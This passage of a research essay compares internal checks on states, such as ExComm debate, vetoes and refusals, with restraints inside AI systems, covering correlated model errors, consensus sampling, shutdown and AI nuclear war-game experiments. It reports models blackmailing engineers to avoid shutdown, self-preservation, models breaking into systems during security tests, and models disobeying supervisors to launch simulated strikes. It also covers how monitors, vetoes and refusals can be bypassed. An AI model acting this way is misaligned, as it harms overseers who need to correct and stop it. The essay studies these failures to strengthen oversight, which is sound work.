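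If two models both misjudge a hard case, the second will not catch the first's error and so will not restrain it, whatever caused the mistake. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Adding a differently trained model may help if similar training is to blame, but not if the case is hard for every model.

Some combinations of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 more recent models. They looked for shared patterns in the models' answers to open-ended prompts by compressing the answers, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten standard tests. Shared mistakes exceeded chance by about half as much among the pairs with the most different patterns as among the most similar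 pairs. The overall correlation was modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but it had the same direction on all ten tests.

Studies of forecasting report higher correlations, though similar reasoning does not explain all of the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is automatic, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions during training.

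Copies of one model are more alike still. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model bet on questions with two possible answers. The correlation ρ between their errors was about 0.70. They estimated how many independent forecasters *n* correlated ones are worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

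Ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and under the formula any number of copies is worth at most 1/ρ, or 1.43, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the experiments, 40 copies were no more accurate than one. Ten different models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.40, were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Much of the similarity in errors came from a late stage of training that adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of small models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

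These figures come from small models and from questions that many people get wrong, so they may not apply to larger systems deciding about force. They still show how much correlation could matter. In a simple model, five systems each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring an attack. With probability ρ, all five share one judgment; otherwise, they judge independently.

| Correlation between the systems | All five favour the attack | At least one favours it |
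|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 0.4 (as for different models) | 4 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 0.7 (as for copies of one model) | 7 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 1 (identical) | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

If all five have to agree to an attack, similarity removes most of the protection that independent judges would give. But it makes an attack less likely if any one of them can attack alone, because there are fewer separate chances for one to go wrong.

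These studies all measure mistakes, not aims, and two systems with the same beliefs could still have different aims. But people who share an aim can disagree because their beliefs differ, as Kennedy and LeMay did. Systems with the same aims and the same mistaken beliefs would have little to disagree about.

### Whether the system would act as one, and for what

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that pursues its goals consistently. In 2022, Grace questioned whether AI systems would do this. She argued that a system could behave purposefully in many situations without ranking all possible outcomes in a stable order, and she doubted that economic pressure would necessarily push developers to build systems with such a ranking. A system without one might never form a plan to dominate the world, or might not stick to it.

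This makes the motive less likely, but inconsistency provides little restraint once a motive exists. If a system refuses to carry out an irreversible harmful act nine times and then does it the tenth time, the earlier refusals have not prevented the harm. Inconsistent tendencies restrain a system only if the tendency to refuse can block the tendency to act.

Copies may also diverge because they receive different instructions, see different information and build up separate memories. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. When they told some copies to bet against the truth, those copies' errors correlated at −0.33 with the honest copies' errors, so one model can take both sides of a dispute.

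Whoever writes the instructions can usually rewrite them, though, so this kind of division may last only as long as that person or system maintains it. The Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bomb similarly depended on Truman. Shulman, whom Bostrom quotes, also described how an operator could keep copies from drifting apart by replacing each one, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved state. This would erase what the old copy had learned, so operators who need agents with long memories may prefer to accept some drift.

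Different people may also control different copies. Grace noted in 2014 that an AI could exceed the rest of humanity in total ability and still not be "a strategic unit", because its instances might work for different parties. Bostrom made a similar concession in an endnote. If a group of people controls the AI, its members may still have reason to fear one another, unless they find new ways to make binding agreements.

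That division among people might not last either. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligent system strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain. A leader who could staff the army and police with loyal copies of the system would no longer depend on officers who might refuse an order. The AI would then have removed the division even though it had no aims of its own.

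The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same reading guide, doubted that a small group would get a decisive advantage. New technologies usually spread, and he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Without such a jump, an AI would face rivals that could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation could restrain it even if it had no internal divisions.

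An undivided agent with good aims would not need an internal rival to restrain it, even if it had a decisive advantage. War could have been more likely if a rival had been able to veto Truman's refusal to use the bomb or Kennedy's private offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

But good aims restrain a system only if it has them, and copying the system makes any mistake about its aims much more serious. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that training has left a model willing to do great harm. If its aims stay the same in every copy, there is also a 1 per cent chance that 10,000 copies are all willing, leaving none to stop them. A group of 10,000 people with the same individual odds would almost certainly include someone willing, but about 9,900 would not be, and some of them might stop the others.

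## Which restraints have counterparts inside an AI system

Copies with the same aims would not stop one another, but an AI system usually contains more than copies of a model. Developers train habits into the model, write fixed procedures around it, and sometimes add other models that can block what it produces. They can also retrain it or switch it off. Each of these arrangements resembles a restraint on states, but they often lack the feature that made the original restraint work.

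### Trained habits and fixed procedures

The Air Force's routines restrained Kennedy, to the extent they did, because nobody had prepared the small strike he wanted. The closest counterpart in an AI model is a habit learned in training, such as refusing to help plan an attack. But the model may still be able to plan the attack, whereas the Air Force had no small strike ready. The habit restrains the model only if it holds in situations unlike those in training.

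Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had shown that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless was ordinary chat. The tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own, and the harmless behavior it had learned in chat did not reliably carry over. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

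Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refuses a temptation very similar to those in the tests cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers in the examples also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A very different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked as well with a small fraction of the text. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

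A good test score can mislead. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations brought its rate of blackmail close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Organizations tend to keep following a routine in situations it doesn't suit, as the Pacific Fleet did on 7 December 1941. An AI system's trained habit can fail in the opposite way, by disappearing when the situation changes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training in how to behave could generalize to different values, depending on documents they had been given beforehand. In December 2026, Lindsey published *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as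 its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattering the user. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew these failures well and had public tests for them, while they have no comparable collection of real decisions about starting a war.

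Habits can also push a system towards harm, as routines did in 1962. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Fixed procedures in the surrounding software are closer to what held back the Air Force. A system with no connection to any weapon cannot fire one, whatever its habits, but this protects people only until somebody makes a connection. The lack of a ready-made plan is also a restraint. The Air Force needed about a week to prepare a surgical strike after first dismissing the idea. A team of AI agents that can write its own software might need only hours, so the lack of a plan would protect people for less time.

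### Agents that argue before acting

Developers can have several agents argue about a plan before any of them acts, much as the members of the ExComm did. But those members had partly different aims, different information and some power of their own, while a team of agents may have only different roles.

Different information is the easiest of these to provide. Arkhipov may have calmed Savitsky because he saw a signal that the captain had not read. A second copy of a model would add little if it had the same inputs, but it might notice something important if it had a different camera or set of documents.

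Different aims are harder to provide. A developer can tell one agent to act as the critic, and giving copies different roles does make their errors somewhat less alike. But the critic then objects because of its instructions, and its objection says little about the plan. Suppose that one plan in ten is dangerous. If the critic objects to every plan, the chance that a plan is dangerous is still 10 per cent after it objects. If a reviewer objects to 80 per cent of dangerous plans and 10 per cent of safe ones, an objection raises the chance to

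0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47 per cent

The assigned critic can still help by finding a good argument. The deciding agent has to judge that argument on its merits, because it learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected.

Such agents most clearly lack power. An official who loses an argument can resign, talk to Congress or wait for a better moment. An agent has no followers and no post to resign from, and its operator can delete its objection. Krasner objected that the president chooses his advisers and decides who may speak to him. An operator has much more control, since he also writes the agents' instructions and can restart the discussion if he dislikes the result.

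Persuasion is the restraint that carries over to an AI system. It was also most of what President Kennedy's advisers could do in the first week of the crisis, and a single model that weighs arguments for and against a plan may get some of the same benefit. Some researchers describe a model as containing several characters, and in one test Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name. But nobody has shown that such characters can stop one another.

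Persuasion works best when someone can check the claims. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, models break a complicated claim into steps small enough to verify. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) that it is unclear how a claim such as "this image contains no secret messages" would fit into a debate.

### Components that can block an output

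A veto player can block an action without persuading anyone. Developers can build a similar restraint into an AI system by releasing an output only if it passes a test. Usually a person, a program or another model inspects the output. But researchers have proved that inspecting the output alone cannot detect some hidden messages and flaws in computer code. Kalai and colleagues therefore compare how likely several models were to produce the same output.

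Their algorithm, consensus sampling, uses *k* models. Its user chooses a number *s* of models to rely on as safe, without having to know which ones they are, and a maximum number of rounds, *R*. In each round the algorithm does three things:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and takes an output from it.
2. It calculates how likely each of the *k* models was to produce exactly that output.
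3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.

If it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds, it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

An output that only one model was likely to produce will probably be rejected. This can throw away a brilliant answer, but Kalai and colleagues think the loss is unavoidable, since the model that stands out might be the malicious one. In their example from cryptography, the American standards agency adopted a random number generator that looked like the most elegant design available, and it later emerged that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

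The guarantee covers any set of harmful outputs, even one that nobody has defined in advance:

chance of a harmful output ≤ R · (average risk of the *s* safest models)

In a small example, three models (*k* = 3), two of them safe (*s* = 2), each recommend a response to a crisis. The safe models, A and B, recommend an attack 1 per cent of the time, and model C always does.

| Recommendation | A | B | C | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
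|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% | 20% | 60% |
| Blockade | 39% | 59% | 0% | 32.7% | 19.5% | 60% |
| Attack | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34% | 1% | 3% |

Picking a model at random and following it would lead to an attack 34 per cent of the time. One round of consensus sampling recommends waiting 20 per cent of the time, a blockade 19.5 per cent and an attack 1 per cent, and gives no answer the remaining 59.5 per cent. Allowing more rounds raises both the chance of getting an answer and the chance of recommending an attack. With up to three rounds, the chance of recommending an attack is about 1.9 per cent, within the guaranteed limit of 3 per cent, and the chance of no answer falls to 21 per cent.

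The choice of *s* works like a voting rule. If *s* is 1, acceptance depends on the lowest likelihood any model gives an output, so each model can veto an output by giving it zero likelihood. If *s* is 2, it takes two models to block an output completely, which is why "wait" can pass although model C would never recommend it.

### When too few of the models are safe

Suppose that model B also always recommends an attack, while the user still sets *s* at 2. Two models then give "wait" and "blockade" no chance, so neither can ever pass. The models' likelihoods of recommending "attack" are 1, 100 and 100 per cent, and its chance of acceptance is 75 per cent. Over three rounds the algorithm recommends an attack 88 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no answer. Picking a model at random would lead to an attack only 67 per cent of the time. The guarantee still holds but is useless, because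 its upper limit, three times the average risk of the two safest models, is more than 100 per cent.

Setting *s* at 1 would keep the chance of an attack at about 3 per cent. But the algorithm would then abstain 97 per cent of the time and could never recommend anything except an attack. Model C alone would cause this, even if A and B are both safe.

To be both safe and useful, the method therefore needs a majority of safe models, and those models also have to overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the lowest likelihood that the safe models give to each output and adding these up. For A and B in the first example, it is 40 + 39 + 1 = 80 per cent. With two safe models out of three, the chance of no answer is at most

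(1 − overlap/2)^R

which comes to 21.6 per cent over three rounds. In long texts the overlap can be tiny, because two safe models will rarely choose the same words. For a yes-or-no decision, overlap is simply agreement. The method is thus better suited to deciding whether to attack than to checking a detailed war plan, where most of the harm might be in the details.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling never did. With one round, it returned no picture for 37 per cent of the prompts, but with four it returned one for every prompt. The test was easy, though, because the unsafe source stood out by giving its own version of each picture a probability of one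 and every other version zero. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

Even when the guarantee applies, a risk of 1.9 per cent per decision adds up to about a 62 per cent chance of at least one recommendation to attack in 50 independent decisions. Most of this risk comes from the safe models, whose risk alone would reach about 39 per cent. The method can only pass on the safety of the best models, and Kalai and colleagues say the safe models need a risk far below 1/*R*. They also leave open how to extend the method to agents that act repeatedly.

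An attacker who relies on a hidden flaw has to plant it in more than *k* − *s* of the models, which may be difficult. But the same manipulative prompts work on many current models, so models that are safe in ordinary use can fail together.

Like a veto in a government, the method protects people only when doing nothing is safe. Kalai and colleagues count abstaining as safe by definition. But if a system is asked whether to call off an attack already under way, abstaining may let the attack continue. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. When every round has failed, it has a 50% chance of returning one of the best-scoring rejected outputs. This avoids some deadlocks but makes the veto a much weaker restraint.

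### A model that declines a step

A model can also refuse partway through a task, as the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo on B-130 did when he told his captain that he could not arm it without permission. An AI agent may be the first to notice that something is wrong, such as a hospital on a list of targets.

Refusal mattered in states partly because a commander could not easily replace the people who refused, but the operator of an AI system can send the same request to a fresh copy that has no record of the first refusal. The operator can also reword the request or split the task into parts that each look harmless. Once its session has ended, an agent that refused cannot warn other copies the way an officer could warn his colleagues.

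*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have so far needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, who can refuse, and that replacing these people with AI would remove that check.

Replacing independent units with copies of one AI model could make an operation much more likely to go ahead. Suppose an operation needs at least 18 of 20 units to obey, and each unit has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them obey is about 21 per cent. Now suppose copies of one model run all 20 units, and they either all obey or all refuse. If the chance that they refuse is still 20 per cent, the operation has an 80 per cent chance of going ahead.

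The same uniformity could make refusal more effective. A model that almost always refused unlawful orders would leave a leader with no units at all, which human soldiers have rarely done. In its constitution for Claude, a statement of the model's intended values, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused.

Whether that refusal lasts depends on who controls the training. The Air Force had to notice Major Hering's question about the president's sanity before it could remove him from the missile force. A government that could retrain the model could remove the tendency to refuse from every unit at once, without looking for doubters. It would also lose officials like Melvin Laird, who seems to have stalled Nixon by blaming the weather, and a system that carries out orders immediately would give an angry leader less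 time to reconsider.

Automation would also remove people who exceed their orders, like the officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba, so obedient machines could make some accidental wars less likely. But they would make a deliberate attack easier. When a president can order an attack alone, the people who carry it out are the last who can object, and the machines would replace them.

### Developers who can retrain the system or shut it down

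Khrushchev's colleagues could depose him because they had power of their own in the party. No part of a model can depose another part in this way. In a team of agents, a managing agent may be able to stop the others, but that is more like an employer dismissing staff. The people who can remove the whole system are outside it, at the company that built or runs it.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of rules for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public comment. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing industry concern about keeping control of future systems. THE Journal reported that month that the models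 must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft is therefore evidence of what the company wants, but little evidence of how its models behave.

Fear of losing office restrained some leaders, but the rule about shutdown requires almost the opposite attitude. In the earlier example about starting a war, a leader who was likely to lose office after a defeat attacked only if his chance of winning was above about 65 per cent. If he had not cared about staying in office, the threshold would have been 10 per cent. The threat of removal likewise does not deter a system that accepts shutdown with complete indifference.

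Developers still have good reason to want that indifference. A system that valued staying in operation might be afraid to misbehave, but it would also have a reason to fight shutdown. In the tests that led to *Teaching Claude Why*, some models resorted to blackmail. Fear could also make a system hide its mistakes. Khrushchev may have found it harder to settle because his colleagues could punish him for a retreat, and a system that expected retraining after every admitted error would have a similar reason to persist.

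Shutdown therefore restrains an AI system mainly by removing it, and it prevents harm only if people notice the danger in time. The rule against hiding reasoning is meant to help them notice, but it may not be enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may have less to read even when a model is not trying to hide anything. A system with the decisive advantage that Bostrom described could probably prevent its own shutdown, so shutdown is weakest as a restraint in the case that worried him most.

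### The system's own values

After August 1945, Truman's dislike of the atomic bomb could restrain its use because he controlled it. The counterpart in an AI system is the system's own values. Values affect what an actor wants, so they are not a check, which can stop an actor who wants to go ahead. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, similarly distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options. But Truman's values also limited other people's options, because he kept the bombs away from the generals. A powerful system with good values might likewise refuse to give dangerous capabilities to others.

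Developers can influence a model's values more directly than voters can influence a president's. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word document used directly in training. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The documents and stories alone produced this large improvement, and Anthropic combines such documents with other training. But a 19 per cent rate would still be alarming in a system that nobody else could stop.

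Nobody could be sure in advance how Truman would use sole control of the bomb, and the same problem arises with AI. Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going against its developers "dangerous inputs". His plan begins by ensuring that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs. That behaviour must then carry over to dangerous inputs, where developers cannot safely test it first. The same problem of generalization limits trained habits, but here a single failure might be irreversible.

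Good values also have to carry over when one AI system replaces another. Truman's control over the bomb passed to Eisenhower, who gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and each new model goes through its own training, so its developers have to establish its values again.

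## Experiments with AI agents that deliberate about force

Some researchers have put AI models in charge of simulated states to find out how they use power. What they can learn about internal restraint from such a game depends on whether any agent could block an attack or only advise against it, and on whether the agents were copies of one model.

### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight imaginary nations interact for 14 simulated days. One agent controlled each nation, and all eight agents in each simulation used the same model. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The agents chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear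 attack.

Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, which began without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated afterwards. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions. They made up about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. GPT-4-Base once explained a strike by noting that many countries had nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

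Because each nation was a single agent, nobody inside it could advise against or block an attack. The eight copies of a model did not restrain one another, since each worked for a different nation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used the same arrangement, with one model running all six nations.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models advised an American president during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. In separate games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote the conversation of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

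The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". This continued even when the instructions stressed that the players had to discuss the problem to reach agreement. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices. Longer conversations led to more aggressive choices and fewer cautious ones, such as holding fire. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression.

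None of these advisers had a veto. In the second half of the game, the president used a new AI weapon regardless of what the team had recommended, and it accidentally caused Chinese casualties. One model also wrote every adviser's lines, so the exercise resembled one person imagining a committee. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce less of this false harmony.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

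In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached at least a strategic nuclear threat | Reached strategic nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
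|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. (King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives that figure for threats, but Payne's paper gives it for use.) The models chose none of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne told Axios that the agents were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

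The rules probably explain some of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that was trying to win therefore always had a reason to escalate, and conceding would usually have lost it territory.

Each leader also decided alone, even though one of the two leader profiles described a president who "values consultation with advisors". The only internal restraint came from the models' own tendencies, which depended heavily on the situation. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually stayed below nuclear use and lost every game against another model. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time.

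Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war. It reached that level twice, but only because a rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorized acts. Gemini was the only model that chose it, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed this rule. Three cases are too few for the ratio of accidents to choices to mean much, but unauthorized acts are a real danger, as the downing of the U-2 over Cuba showed.

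In three games, copies of the same model faced each other. The game between two copies of Claude ended after seven turns, and one copy chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the fifth. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, so they show only that having the same model on both sides does not determine the outcome.

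A supervisor's instructions may not be enough to restrain a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

### Replaying the Cuban Missile Crisis

In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had two agents play the United States and the Soviet Union through the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis. The simulation ended peacefully but with tense relations. When the researchers made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, small clashes broke out and the simulation ended in a limited conflict. Each state was a single agent, so the simulation did not include the ExComm advisers who could have argued with Kennedy.

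The peaceful ending is weak evidence about the agents, because a supervising agent checked for departures from the storyline and introduced events to correct them. The measure of realism was also weak. One program rated the agents' decisions for similarity to history, scoring them 53.5 in the peaceful version and 50.9 in the version with fighting.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) treats the crisis as a game of at most four moves. Across 60 runs, 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation, although only about half began the way the real crisis did. The comparison covers what the governments did to each other but not their internal debates.

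These results are far more peaceful than Payne's. The models may have been more cautious because they recognized a crisis that had ended without war, but the games' rules also differed too much for the comparison to show this.

### What discussion does to a group of agents

Experiments on group discussion give little reason to expect that adding agents will moderate a decision. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in a group of two or three copies of the same model.

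All six models became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting rating by about 80 per cent in dilemmas about direct harm. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. Human groups shift in a similar direction.

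No agent had a veto, and the copies began without assigned disagreements, so discussion alone weakened a moral objection. This need not make a group more warlike, because weighing the consequences usually counts against a nuclear attack, as it did in *NSC-68*. But a group that relies on its judgment of the consequences loses some protection if that judgment is wrong.

Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already favoured, which psychologists call group polarization. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found little sign of this among AI agents. Their average shift across 24 set-ups was −0.09 points on the opinion scale, though one wording of the agents' profiles produced −0.44. These agents only gave opinions and had no action to block. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a group of hawkish agents will tend to stay about as hawkish as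 it was at the start.

Conformity is better documented. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that AI agents moved towards their peers' answers more strongly than people did, and that following a wrong majority even once could cancel the benefit of working together. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. Let *c* be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, *a* the rate at which they come to accept an answer because they have stated it, and γ the net rate at which they correct themselves. The discussion can succeed only if

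c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, for example, agents have to withhold dissent less than 25 per cent of the time. Telling them not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful.

An agent that gives way to its peers may still hold the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested agents on questions that need an intermediate fact. Naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for instance, requires identifying France. When scripted peers pressed an agent into a wrong answer, its internal activity often still represented the correct intermediate fact. Counting the agents who agree can therefore overstate agreement, although the result does not show that the agent privately believed its first answer. The Presidium's unanimity in October 1962 was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

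A designer can also assign one agent to object. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) describes a "catfish agent" that does this in medical cases, where it can break up a premature agreement and lead the group to the correct answer. However, a diagnosis is easier to check than a forecast that a rival state will retaliate.

In all these discussions, an objecting agent can persuade the others but cannot stop them. Even a rule that requires agreement may not give it a veto. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares consensus, voting and a single judge as ways to reach a decision. In its voting systems, if the agents fail to decide within the round limit, the first agent's answer stands. If that agent had proposed an attack, the attack would be approved despite the deadlock.

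### Objections to the experiments

Models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War, so they may be imitating familiar stories. Payne accepts that his fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, but replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the same background produced very different behaviour in the three models. He also argues that imitating the Cold War should have led to careful crises that stopped short of nuclear use.

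This shows that the setting did not determine the results, but the models could still have learned different lessons from similar texts. Cold War writing does not point only towards caution. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI trained on the doctrines of 1962 might have decided to launch. Rivera and colleagues suspect that scholars' interest in how conflicts escalate biased the models in their study towards escalation, though they did not test this.

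Another objection is that any disagreement among the agents comes from their instructions. In the 2024 simulations, the instructions did not produce disagreement. Newer agents respond better to a request for dissent, but a result that depends on the request is weak evidence of what they would do without it. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Rivera and colleagues concede the same about their own prompts and call their study an illustrative proof of concept.

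A game also carries no real stakes. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the agents that their actions would have real consequences and not mentioning a simulation, but a model might still recognize that it is in a game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, a model's behaviour could differ less between a game and a real crisis than a person's would, though nobody has tested this.

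War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls it a category error to treat games between AI models as war gaming, because war gaming is meant to study human judgment. But it says such games can help researchers understand the models themselves, which is the relevant use here.

### A direct test of a veto

None of these experiments compares the same model in the same crisis with and without an independent veto. Such a test could use four versions of the game. In the first, a single agent decides. In the second, another agent can advise it but not stop it. In the third, the other agent is a copy of the first and must consent to any attack. The fourth gives that veto to a differently trained model instead. A fifth version could replace the second agent with consensus sampling. All versions with two agents should allow the same amount of discussion, since longer conversations made the 2024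 teams more aggressive.

The chance of an attack in the versions with a veto is

P(the first agent proposes it) · P(the second consents, given the proposal)

Suppose an agent deciding alone attacks in 40 per cent of games, and a second agent then gets a veto. If the second agent accepts 40 per cent of the first's proposals, the rate falls to 16 per cent. If it is a copy that always agrees, the rate stays at 40 per cent. The veto could even raise the rate if the first agent relied on the second to catch its mistakes. The first might then propose an attack in 60 per cent of games, and if the second accepted 80 per cent of those proposals, the rate would be 48 per cent.

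Researchers should also start some games of each version at peace and others with an attack already under way, because a veto over calling off an attack could prolong it. They would need about 120 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 30 to 15 per cent, compared with the 21 games in Payne's whole tournament.
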